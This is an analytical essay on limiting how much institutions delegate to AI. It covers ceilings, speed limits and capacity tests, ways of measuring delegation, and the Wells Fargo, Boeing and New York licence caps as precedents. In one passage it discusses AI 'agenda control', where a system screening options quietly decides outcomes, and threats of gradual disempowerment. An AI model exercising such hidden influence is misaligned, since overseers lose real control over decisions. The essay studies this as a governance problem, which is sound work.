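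The most serious objection to limits on delegation is that people may have to delegate in order to learn whether delegation is safe. Environmental economists argued about the same problem in land development long before anyone applied it to AI. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the case for some development gets stronger if people can learn only by developing the land, but they asked whether learning does require development, and how much. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting, whereas biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Their critic had assumed that any amount of development would reveal everything, in which case a small trial is enough.

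AI in a benefits office involves both kinds of learning. The office could catch the error on part-time earnings by running the system on old claims and comparing its answers with those of experienced caseworkers. A shadow deployment, in which the system processes live claims without its output taking effect, would catch more. But neither test would show whether claimants give up appealing when a machine refuses them, or whether staff stop reading the drafts. Gans makes the same distinction between direct effects, which lab tests can identify, and effects that depend on how people respond, which they miss.

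A cap allows some use, so the office can learn more under a cap than under a ban. If the office's chance of detecting harm equals the share of claims it automates, as in Gans's model, a cap at share *x* in the worked example is worth 10*x* − 2 + 7 − 12(1 − *x*), or 22*x* − 7. A 60% cap is worth 6.2, only slightly more than full automation, and a cap below about 55% is worse than no cap. The office does best with the highest cap at which its staff could still take the work back. But most of its learning may come from the first few thousand claims, in which case it would learn nearly as much under a much lower cap.

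Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a firm that can deploy an AI system, run a pilot or wait. The pilot beats waiting only if what the firm's staff learn from it is worth more than it costs, so a pilot whose lessons don't carry over to the full system isn't worth running. Tewari, who works for an investment firm, also finds that learning from full deployment can be valuable enough to outweigh the benefit of waiting. Regulators usually don't know which of these situations a firm is in. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time, and find that a limit on the rate of scaling, adjusted as new information arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

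### What delay costs

The forgone gains, 4 units in the worked example, may be lives rather than money. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most extreme form of this argument, about AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that such an AI might cure. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with the AI's help, launching it raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%.

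That calculation adds up only the years of life of people alive today. By the same reasoning, it would be right to kill 97% of them so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which few people would accept. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. But anyone who defends a delay still has to count the people who die during it.

Bostrom's results on timing are more useful for designing a cap. The longest waits make sense when safety improves slowly but enough to justify the delay. A short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, and waiting usually achieves little if it hardly improves. Most of the recommended delays are under ten years, and many are zero. Bostrom also favours a brief pause before full deployment in many scenarios, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

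An ordinary institution should do the same calculation, with smaller numbers. Suppose a diagnostic AI would save 100 lives a year if a group of hospitals used it for every patient. Capping its use at 60% of patients would forgo 40 of those lives each year. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault, and that the cap gives the hospitals an 80% chance of finding it and switching back in time. Even if maintaining the option to switch back cost nothing, the fault would have to kill more than 1,000 people to justify one year of the cap. A city that holds back robotaxis makes the same kind of trade if they crash less often than human drivers.

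Defenders of a cap can reply that the losses from delay and the harm avoided are both uncertain, that a trial's early results may exaggerate the benefit, and that many delays are recoverable. A claimant whose decision comes six weeks late can receive back pay, although that does little for someone who has been evicted in the meantime. But a cap still needs an end date, and should last only as long as the institution is learning something that could change its decision. In the worked example, if the harm took two periods to appear, the office would lose 6 in each period to avoid an expected loss of 12, and would at best break even.

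### Options that nobody would use

An office might keep the option to reverse for years and then fail to use it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that assigns each task to whoever does it at the lowest cost, after allowing for risk. In the model, once AI becomes cheaper than a person for a task, the organisation never gives that task back to the person, as long as the person's costs and the organisation's constraints stay the same.

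That last condition allows for exceptions. Under the model, an institution would be able to return to people if the AI turned out to be riskier than expected or if a new rule intervened, which are the events the option exists for. The benefits office in the opening example had to act because it received a court order. Other institutions may have only a worrying audit, and because switching back would be expensive, their managers will have reason to dispute it.

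So *q* is the chance that the office notices the harm, decides to reverse and has people who can do the work. If each step has an 80% chance of success given the ones before it, *q* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and the cap is barely worthwhile. At 75% each, *q* is about 0.42 and the cap is not worthwhile. Better monitoring alone won't change that if managers would ignore the results. An office can raise *q* by deciding in advance what error rate will trigger a return to human decisions and who has the authority to order it.

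### Caps that preserve no skill

The office could also stay within the 60% limit and still lose its caseworkers' skills. It might give them only the easiest claims, or let them copy the AI's suggestions and record the decisions as human. The Polish endoscopists' results suggest that even regular unaided work may not be enough to maintain skills. The cap would still limit how many claims a faulty system could affect, but the office would have spent money to preserve expertise that it lost anyway.

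The office may be able to keep the skill while giving up less. Suppose it automated everything and spent the same 2 units on a reserve of caseworkers, who practised on a sample of real claims that the AI also decided. If this kept the work fully reversible and the office always detected harm in time, the reserve option would be worth 10 − 2 + 7 = 15, compared with 11 for the cap. Even a reserve that succeeded 70% of the time would be worth 11.4, slightly more than a cap that never failed.

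To be justified, then, the cap has to do something that a well-trained reserve can't. It might keep enough people in work to handle the full volume, which a small reserve couldn't. It might also give them responsibility for real decisions, which would matter if practice without consequences turns out to be a poor substitute. Or it might keep the office's records, procedures and managers suited to human decisions. These advantages are plausible, but there is little evidence on their size, and an institution that wants a cap should first estimate what a reserve would cost.

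### Which functions pass

Temporary limits make the most sense where a serious fault could stay hidden for a while, people would otherwise need years to rebuild their ability to do the work, and those affected can tolerate some delay. The verdicts below are judgments based on these conditions, not measurements.

| Function | Does a temporary cap pass? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding contested benefit claims | Probably | Errors may surface only in court, caseworkers take a long time to train, and back pay can make up for some of the delay |
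| Assessing risks to children | Probably, if the AI's advantage is small | Outcomes can take years to appear and the work relies on judgment that is hard to rebuild |
| Adding up part-time earnings | No | Anyone can check a sample, and people can relearn the task quickly |
| Blocking fraudulent card payments in real time | No | No human team could handle the volume, so there is no human process to return to |
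| Reading scans where AI clearly saves lives | Usually not | Every patient left out bears a cost, and a practising reserve may preserve the skill |

Irreversible decisions are different from irreversible delegation, though the two are easily confused. *Metis AI* (2026) uses Arrow and Fisher's argument to identify digital tasks that resist automation because their consequences can't be undone. A bank may be unable to recover a transfer to a criminal, which calls for a check on each large payment, but with hundreds of trained clerks it could stop using AI for transfers immediately. A benefits office can correct a wrong refusal years later, but after delegating claims to AI it may have nobody left who can do so.

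*When Not to Automate* (2026) gives an adviser in a bank branch 0.90 on a scale where a score above 0.70 means keeping a person in the role, with AI assistance. The adviser's score reflects customers' expectations, the bank's reputation and staff morale, which may be good reasons to keep the adviser but are little help in judging how hard it would be to bring one back. The protocol also scores how much of a role's judgment people can write down and how often exceptions arise, which are better guides to reversibility.

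Option value helps least with the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* about society's overall dependence on AI. Gans leaves concentration of power out of the model because it isn't clear that learning could guide policy on it. Dependence may build through a long series of sensible decisions, with no equivalent of the court order, and nobody has a good estimate of *q* for that case. Someone who wants a broad cap for this reason has to argue that human participation is worth the sacrifice even if no warning ever comes.

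## Choosing what to count as a delegated decision

A 60% cap can't be applied until someone decides what it is a percentage of. This looked easy in the benefits office, because each claim counted as one decision and all claims counted equally, but few institutions make such uniform decisions.

Suppose a lender made 100,000 loans last year. Its AI approved 90,000 loans of $1,000 each, and loan officers approved 10,000 loans of $50,000 each. The officers had a recommendation from the AI for 8,000 of their loans and followed it 97% of the time. The AI's share of the lender's decisions could be any of four figures, depending on whether decisions are weighted by loan size and whether those made with the AI's recommendation are included.

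| | AI decisions only | AI decisions plus followed advice |
|---|---|---|
| By number of loans | 90% | 98% |
| By value of loans | 15% | 81% |

The loans the AI decides alone add up to $90 million out of $590 million. The 7,760 large loans on which officers followed its advice add another $388 million. Under a 60% cap, the lender complies easily if the regulator counts dollars and ignores advice, but breaks the rule on the other three measures. A cap on the number of loans would shift 30,000 small loans, worth $30 million in total, from the AI to officers without reducing the AI's influence over the large ones.

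### The four choices

Anyone who states what share of decisions is delegated to AI has chosen, explicitly or not, what counts as one decision, how much weight each decision gets, which decisions make up the total, and how to count decisions that people make with AI advice.

The table counts each loan as one decision, but a lender could count several. Suppose it logs three decisions per loan: confirming the applicant's identity, estimating their income, and approving the loan. If the AI makes all three for small loans and the first two for large ones, it makes 290,000 of 300,000 decisions, or 97%, even though officers still approve every large loan.

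Decisions can also be weighted by the time they would take an officer. If a small loan would take 15 minutes and a large one five hours, the AI does 31% of the work by this measure. Dollars measure how much a faulty system could lose, while hours measure how much work officers would have to take back if the lender switched the system off, in this case 22,500 hours a year, or about 14 full-time officers. There is also a case for counting every applicant equally, because a person who needs $1,000 may be hurt more by a refusal than a company that wants $50,000.

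The denominator matters just as much. The AI decides none of the loans above $10,000, or 78% of them if advice that people followed counts as a decision. Counting only loans also leaves out the applicants the lender turned down, who have the most reason to care how it decided.

Advice is the hardest of the four to count and to police. Counting every followed recommendation as an AI decision overstates the AI's influence, since officers would often have reached the same answer alone. The lender could estimate how often by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases. If officers agreed with it 90% of the time when it was hidden and 97% when it was shown, showing it would be moving about 7 decisions in 100 towards the AI's answer. Counting only those 560 of the advised loans as AI decisions would reduce the AI's share by value from 81% to 20%. The 20% figure measures the AI's influence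 on outcomes. If officers have stopped forming their own view, the 81% figure is a better guide to how much practice they have lost, but the lender can't tell from agreement rates whether they have stopped.

### Scoring tasks instead of counting decisions

An institution can avoid some of these problems by listing its tasks and scoring how far AI has taken over each. Economists usually start from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks they involve. Its descriptions are too broad to track automation closely. For example, it lists one task of computer scientists as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers most of what they do.

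Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) offers a finer list for a single field, the research and development (R&D) that produces new AI systems. It covers over 60 tasks in six categories and scores each task from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. The scale would work for other jobs too, and the right-hand column below applies it to the lender.

| Score | What the AI does | At the lender |
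|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Visiting a borrower's premises |
| 1 | Occasional help with lookups or wording | Negotiating with a borrower in difficulty |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | Checking a company's accounts |
| 3 | Large chunks of the task, while a person makes the calls | Large loans, if the officer works through the case |
| 4 | Most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises and approves | Large loans, if the officer only reads the recommendation |
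| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | Small loans |

Unlike a percentage of decisions, the scale distinguishes an officer who uses the AI's analysis from one who approves its answer. A regulator could base a limit on it, for instance by forbidding a score above 3 for large loans. But somebody has to assign the score, and Epoch AI concedes that its own ratings are quite subjective. An average score would also give a trivial task the same weight as a vital one.

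The length of the list is also a choice. Epoch's researchers split a task wherever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times, and they went into more detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. They accept that others might split the work differently. They also point out that AI may make some tasks unnecessary. For example, AI systems that share information in other ways might not need to write each other memos. If humans do fewer tasks, it could therefore mean that AI took them over or that nobody does them any more.

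### Whether checking keeps up

A level of delegation that is safe in one institution can be reckless in another. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore look at the "oversight gap", which is how much oversight the work needs minus how much it gets. Most of them work at GovAI, a research organisation. Their paper, like Epoch's list, concerns AI companies.

Delegation can widen or narrow the oversight gap. An AI that makes fewer mistakes than people reduces the need for oversight, and its logs may be easier to audit than a colleague's memory. But an AI that produces ten times as much work gives reviewers ten times as much to read. Chan and colleagues also distinguish oversight capacity from the oversight people achieve, because a company with excellent reviewers may decide that using them takes too much time.

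They propose 14 metrics. Four of them would transfer to most institutions that delegate decisions.

| Metric | What the institution records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged | Staff may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations |
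| Staff time | Hours spent doing the work, directing AI and reviewing its output | How hard reviewers were thinking |
| Defects | How many AI outputs had defects, how serious they were, when someone found them and what review they had passed | Errors that nobody has found yet |
| Permissions | What the AI may do without human approval | Exceptions, and approvals that are only a formality |

These work best together. If the AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while the defect rate rises, that is more worrying than either change alone. The defect rate comes closest to measuring the gap directly, but it takes the most effort to collect, and people disagree about what counts as a defect in anything more complicated than computer code.

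The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its metrics. Most of them record automation that has already happened, so they may reveal a worrying trend too late to leave much time to respond. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate how much they have automated if they feared government intervention. And a process can be almost fully automated yet still depend on one human task, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that last task could greatly speed up AI progress while hardly changing the metrics. A small change in the metrics can also accompany a serious loss of control. If AI does 59 of an institution's 60 tasks, automating the sixtieth raises the share only from 98% to 100%, but it may remove the only person who could have stopped the process.

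### What usage data show

AI companies can see how customers use their products at a scale no survey could match. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its model Claude into augmentation, where the user works with the AI, and automation, where the user hands a task over. In the first edition, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports figures of 52% and 45% for November 2025, after a period in which automation had been higher.

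The November figures appear to show very little change, but they describe conversations on Claude's website and apps, not the traffic from customers' own software, where Anthropic found that automated use dominated. They therefore include a caseworker asking for help with a letter but leave out a business that connects Claude to its claims system.

A later edition, with data from spring 2026, shows that the product people use can affect how much they delegate more than the task does. Anthropic rated the AI's autonomy in each session from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, its tool for longer independent work, averaged 0.37 points higher than ordinary conversations, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. For example, producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of discussion in ordinary conversations but only one instruction in Claude Code,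 a difference that a list of tasks would not show.

For someone enforcing a cap, the biggest gap in these data is what happens after the conversation. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction, such as to translate a document, with or without later corrections. The user might then check every line of the translation or publish it unread. The data also exclude work that people did without Claude, so 45% is a share of Claude conversations, not of anyone's job. They provide little evidence about skill. In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most reported learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic warns that people can lose skills while believing they are learning.

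### A public record of automated decisions

The European Union already runs a public database that records whether a machine made each content moderation decision. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user reasons and send a copy to the database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires every entry to state whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. A separate field records whether software detected the content.

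In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous six months, filed by 367 platforms, and put the share of fully automated decisions at 43%. This may well be the largest count of delegated decisions, and all four choices affect it.

Counting partially automated decisions as delegated can by itself double the measured share of delegated decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, and Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated. Each filed about 169 million statements, so their combined automated share is about 46% if only full automation counts and at least 95% if partial automation counts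 too.

Platforms also fill in the field inconsistently. Facebook and Instagram marked no decision as fully automated, although their own periodic reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual but also recorded acting on the same day users posted the content, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The number of decisions also differs between platforms' own reports and the database. YouTube's report lists 30 million non-advertising actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database lists 170,000.

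The 43% is also far from typical of the platforms behind it. According to Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost all about product listings it has taken down. Any total across platforms therefore mostly reflects one shopping service. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) examined 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that they enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. Both findings can be true because they cover different platforms and periods.

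Finally, the database contains only restrictions. When software examines a post and leaves it up, nobody files a statement, so the database can't show what share of all moderation decisions is automated. To calculate that share, a regulator would need platforms to also report what their systems leave up.

### Who could decide without whom

For a few important decisions, it may be better to ask whose agreement an outcome requires. Moon and Boudreaux take this approach, using three metrics to describe which coalitions can settle the outcome, how small those coalitions can be, and who belongs to them. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the outcome.

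Suppose a five-member committee decides the lender's biggest loans by majority vote. Any group of three or more members can approve a loan. There are 16 such groups, of which the ten with exactly three members are minimal. The table shows what happens as the committee changes.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Average human share of them | Can AI decide without any person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
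| 5 people | 10 | 3 | 100% | No |
| 3 people and 2 AI systems | 10 | 3 | 60% | No |
| 2 people and 3 AI systems | 10 | 3 | 40% | Yes |
| 3 people, after two leave | 3 | 2 | 100% | No |
| 4 people who advise and 1 AI system that decides | 1 | 1 | 0% | Yes |

Replacing a third person with an AI system lowers the human share from 60% to 40% and lets the AI systems approve a loan even if every person on the committee objects. A participation threshold that required at least one person in every decisive coalition would permit the second committee and forbid the third. No AI has a vote in the fourth committee, so a count of AI decisions would show no delegation, even though two people can now make decisions that used to take three. The people on the last committee have no power over its decisions, although they make up 80% of its members.

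Having only one minimal coalition doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost their say, because there would also be only one if all five people had to agree. The metrics measure who could decide, without accounting for who tends to vote together. Two AI members built on the same model might always agree, and would then need to persuade only one person.

The committee can also lose control even if its membership doesn't change. Suppose 40 companies apply for loans and an AI system picks five for the committee to consider. Five people still vote on every loan that reaches them, and every number in the first row of the table stays the same. The AI's share of the committee's decisions is zero, but it has decided the outcome for 35 of the 40 applicants, or 88%. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control and considers it the subtlest way AI can erode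 human agency, because people don't know about the options they never saw.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI handles. Override rates are easy to collect but ambiguous, since a low rate could mean the AI is good or nobody is checking its recommendations. They also miss agenda control, because a committee can't override a shortlist it doesn't question. The lender could test for agenda control by regularly adding a few randomly chosen applications that the AI had rejected to those the committee reviews, without saying which they were. If the committee approved many of them, the AI would be making choices that the committee would not have made.

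### How to cheat the count

Once a measure has legal consequences, institutions have a reason to improve the number instead of the thing it stands for. The lender's AI decides 90% of its loans. It could get that down to a 60% cap, or below, without giving people a single extra loan to decide:

- It could log each large loan as six human decisions, covering matters such as the collateral, the interest rate and the repayment date. People would then make 60,000 decisions out of 150,000, and the AI's share would be exactly 60%.
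- It could have the AI approve small loans in batches of ten and count each batch as one decision. The AI would make 9,000 decisions out of 19,000, or 47%.
- It could ask staff to confirm 50,000 changes of address by hand, which would also bring the AI's share to 60%.

Weighting decisions by value prevents all of these tactics, because splitting a loan doesn't increase its total value and a change of address has no value. But the lender could still lower the AI's share in another way. If decisions that follow the AI's advice count as delegated, the AI's share by value is 81%. The lender could bring it under 60% by making 21 extra loans of $10 million each and having officers decide them without AI advice. The AI would have as much influence as before over every other loan.

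A regulator can make the count harder to inflate by defining a decision as an outcome that the person affected could challenge, such as a loan, a refusal or a benefit award. An institution can't create more of these by editing its logs. Applying the cap separately to each function also stops an institution from using routine changes of address to offset automated loan approvals. The regulator should define both "decision" and "function" before the cap takes effect, while institutions don't yet know which definitions will suit them. The drawback of separate caps is that an institution can no longer automate more of one function in exchange for keeping people in another where they matter more.

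None of this helps if the underlying records are wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check companies' figures or collect the data themselves to a common standard. A common form isn't enough. In the European database, platforms answered the same question about automation in incompatible ways, even though no cap depended on the answer.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

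The right measure depends on what the limit is supposed to protect.

| Purpose | Most suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the damage from a hidden fault | Number or value of cases the AI decides, including advice people nearly always follow | Depends on an agreed unit |
| Keeping the ability to take work back | Hours of work the AI does, compared with the hours that competent staff could supply | Staff may be less competent than their job titles suggest |
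| Keeping people in control of major decisions | Human membership of minimal coalitions, plus checks on the options AI screens out | People may hold votes without using their judgment |
| Making sure that checking keeps up | Defects found by rechecking a random sample, together with reviewers' time | Some defects escape every check |
| Following AI's spread through an occupation | Task scores and usage data | Scores are subjective, and usage data cover one company's customers |
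| Comparing online platforms | The EU database, one platform at a time | Platforms report inconsistently |

Comparing hours is most useful for the benefits office, which found that it couldn't redo 30,000 claims. When the AI decides 95% of claims and five caseworkers remain, the office would need 95 more caseworkers to take back all the decisions. If a staffing floor made it keep 20, it would need 80 more, and its reported level of automation would still be 95%.

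## Choosing between a ceiling and a speed limit

Once a regulator has settled what to count, it can limit how much an institution delegates, how fast that amount grows, or both. Let S(t) be the share of a function that an institution has handed to AI by year t. A delegation cap, or ceiling, requires

S(t) ≤ C

every year, where C is the highest share allowed. A rate limit, or speed limit, requires

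S(t + 1) − S(t) ≤ r

where r is the largest rise allowed, in percentage points.

A capacity-tested limit loosens only when the institution shows that its people can still check the AI's work. If L(t) is the share allowed in year t, then L(t + 1) is L(t) + r after a passed test and L(t) after a failed one. The benefits office could use the yearly week with the AI switched off as its test and set the pass mark at 95% correct decisions. It might also face a seeded-error test, in which an auditor slips known errors into reviewers' work and measures how many they catch. Because a small test can miss a slight decline in skill, the pass mark needs a wide margin.

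The regulator also has to decide how to respond to a failure. Freezing the share is simple, but caseworkers who failed because they were out of practice will get no more practice than before. Forcing the share down gives them more work to practise on but makes claimants wait longer.

### What the limits do to a growing share

Suppose AI decides 20% of the office's claims today and, without a limit, its share would double every year until it decided them all.

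| Year | No limit | Ceiling of 60% | Speed limit of 10 points a year | Capacity-tested limit, with tests failed in years 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 8 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 80% |

If the share starts at 20% and doubles every year with no limit, it reaches 60% after about 1.6 years (20 × 2^t = 60). With a speed limit of 10 percentage points a year, it takes 4 years. A 60% ceiling has no effect for the first 1.6 years and then stops growth completely. The speed limit slows growth from the first day but sets no maximum share.

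The two limits also differ in when they reduce automation. Over the first eight years, the speed limit reduces it by the equivalent of about 2.0 years of full automation, and the ceiling by about 2.4. After that, the speed limit causes no further loss, but the ceiling causes a loss of another 0.4 years of full automation every year. A speed limit therefore suits a temporary problem, such as a system nobody has used at scale, while a ceiling is justified only if the problem is lasting.

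A limit in percentage points also allows each successive increase to remove a larger share of the remaining human work. Going from 20% to 30% automation removes an eighth of the work people still do, while going from 80% to 90% removes half. A regulator worried about the loss of human expertise could instead limit an institution to automating an eighth of the remaining human work each year. The first year's increase would be the same, but after eight years people would still decide about 27% of claims.

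### Which dangers each design addresses

A ceiling protects expertise most directly, because if the benefits office delegates at most 60% of claims to AI, its caseworkers still decide at least 40,000 a year. A speed limit only delays the loss of expertise, unless the office uses the extra time to train reserve staff.

The pace matters more for harm that takes time to appear. Suppose the AI already decides 40% of claims and has a fault that nobody will notice for a year. If its share doubles in that year, the office hands over another 40 points. A 60% ceiling reduces that to 20 points, and a speed limit of 10 points a year reduces it to 10. If the fault takes *d* years to surface, a speed limit of *r* points a year allows at most *r* × *d* more points of exposure, but it doesn't protect the claims that the AI was already deciding. It also helps little if the fault takes ten years to surface,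 because at 10 points a year the office would have automated everything by then.

Sudden dependence is the danger that an institution will dismiss its staff and rebuild its routines around AI before it has arranged any fallback. A speed limit suits this danger best, because training and planning take time. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a similar bottleneck, in which workers displaced by AI queue for limited retraining places. In the model, faster adoption displaces no more people overall, but more of them give up and leave the labour force permanently. The best speed is slower than the market's, and it rises with retraining capacity. The paper is about employment, but an office that can train only five new reviewers a year has a comparable reason to match its pace of adoption to its training capacity. A capacity test makes that adjustment automatically, provided it measures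 the right skills.

All three designs fix a quantity, but a regulator could instead charge institutions for each delegated decision. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches when a regulator is unsure what compliance will cost. Let *b* be how steeply the benefit of one more unit of restraint falls as restraint increases, *c* how steeply its cost rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about that cost. If both curves are straight lines and the error is unrelated to the benefits, the expected advantage of a charge over a quantity limit is σ²(*c* − *b*)/2*c*². A quantity limit is better when *b* is larger than *c*, as it might be if the office could cover an outage with 20 competent caseworkers but not with 15. A charge is better when each delegated claim adds about the same harm but the cost of each further unit of restraint rises quickly, because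 a charge lets each institution delegate more where AI is most useful to it.

### Wells Fargo's asset cap

In cases unrelated to AI, two American regulators have tied a limit on a company's growth to the quality of its controls. Both had to judge when those controls had caught up with the company's operations.

Employees of the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' knowledge. On 2 February 2018, the US central bank barred the bank from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) blames a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk. Wells Fargo could keep taking deposits and making loans as long as its total assets stayed under the limit.

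According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the limit applied to the bank's average assets over two quarters. It would end once an outside reviewer had examined the bank's improved governance and risk management and Federal Reserve officials were satisfied with the result. A second review would follow once the improvements were part of ordinary business.

The first review was due by 30 September 2018, and the chief executive suggested that the bank might satisfy the regulator by then. But the cap lasted seven years and four months, until the Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on 3 June 2025 after doing its own assessment and checking the outside ones. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* explains that the release tests were confidential, so for most of that time outsiders could not tell how close the bank was to passing.

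The cap limited how much business one badly run bank could do, but some of that business moved to other banks. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo* puts the bank's deposits in March 2025 at $1.34 trillion, roughly the same as six years earlier, while JPMorgan Chase's had grown by 56% and Bank of America's by 43%. An analyst estimated that the cap had cost Wells Fargo $540 billion in deposit growth. Much of this was not lost to the economy. Muccigrosso (2025), in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, quotes Siddharth Vij, co-author of a study of the cap, who said that regional banks picked up many of the deposits.

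The bank also reduced its cash and did more short-term lending against securities, according to *How the Fed’s asset cap changed Wells Fargo*. In 2018 its total assets fell by $56 billion, but its risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6% to 65.8% of the total, as *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reports. Other large American banks did not become riskier that year. The increase at Wells Fargo was small, but it is what we would expect from a rule that counts safe and risky assets equally.

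The evidence on whether the cap worked is mixed. The bank overhauled its risk management, outside reviewers examined the changes, and the Federal Reserve accepted them. Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in 2019, reported spending more than half his time on the problem, which suggests that the cap got management's attention. But regulators fined the bank $250 million in 2021, citing continued problems in its mortgage business, and in early 2023 American Banker called the cap's effectiveness "somewhat inconclusive". The cap also came with new directors and orders to improve risk management, so nobody can say how much the cap itself contributed. Even so, another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, imposed a $434 billion cap on TD Bank's American retail business in 2024 after money-laundering investigations.

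### Boeing's production cap

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four key bolts. Nearly three weeks later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) refused to let Boeing increase 737 MAX production or add production lines until it was satisfied that the company had resolved its quality-control problems. It also sent more inspectors into the factories.

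The resulting limit was 38 aircraft a month. Air Freight News reported that Boeing was still trying to stabilise production at that rate before the accident, but had told suppliers it would speed up later in the quarter. The cap therefore mostly blocked planned growth and did not force Boeing to cut back.

The limit stayed at 38 for about 21 months. The FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025), and approved 47 in May 2026. According to AviationPros, Boeing tested its system at 47 before the final FAA review. This is the closest of these cases to a capacity-tested limit. The FAA also controlled new production lines, which would otherwise have been an obvious way around the monthly limit. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing's additional 737 line still needed an FAA audit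 in November before it could start deliveries.

The cap hurt airlines. The day after the FAA's announcement, Southwest said it expected fewer aircraft that year, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*. The cap also hurt Boeing, which was already losing money and deep in debt, because manufacturers receive most of an aircraft's price on delivery. But the cap doesn't explain the whole shortfall. In September 2026 the FAA was allowing 47 aircraft a month, and slow wing production was delaying Boeing's attempt to reach that rate, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

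The two increases show that inspectors thought Boeing could build more aircraft safely. That is useful evidence, but a fall in defects per aircraft would be stronger evidence, although such a fall could be due to the extra inspectors.

Boeing's limit rose by 24% in two steps over about 28 months, while Wells Fargo's stayed in place for more than seven years and was then removed all at once. Raising a limit in steps rewards partial improvement and lets the regulator see how the company copes before allowing more. If Boeing's quality had slipped at 42 planes a month, the FAA could have refused to approve 47.

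### New York's for-hire vehicle licences

In August 2018 New York City stopped issuing new for-hire vehicle licences, including those for cars that work for Uber and Lyft. New York City Council's *L.L. 2018/147* (2018) set the freeze at 12 months, during which the city would study the vehicles' effects, and exempted wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Documented's *City Council Passes Cap on For-Hire Vehicles* (2018) quotes Michele Dottin, a driver who supported the law and particularly liked that the cap was temporary. She feared a repeat of the city's taxi medallions, which some owners had collected by the hundred and leased to drivers at high prices.

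The freeze was still in place in early 2026, when the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission again decided against general new licences. Its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) reports 103,618 licensed vehicles, down from 120,126 in August 2019, although trips were rising.

Drivers who couldn't get a licence had to rent a vehicle that already had one, typically for more than $400 a week. That price included the car, insurance and maintenance, so only part of it reflected scarcity. Yet the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2023 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* counted 20,843 licensed vehicles that made no trips in January 2023. The pandemic explains some of this, but owners also had a reason to keep licences they weren't using, because they might be unable to replace them.

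In October 2023 the city reopened licence applications for electric vehicles, partly to help drivers stop renting. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents yellow-cab drivers, sued to stop it. On 8 November a court ordered the city to stop accepting applications after five days, and thousands of people applied before the deadline. The city had made 1,000 electric licences available in its previous round. In the year to February 2024 it issued more than 7,800, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2024 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2024).

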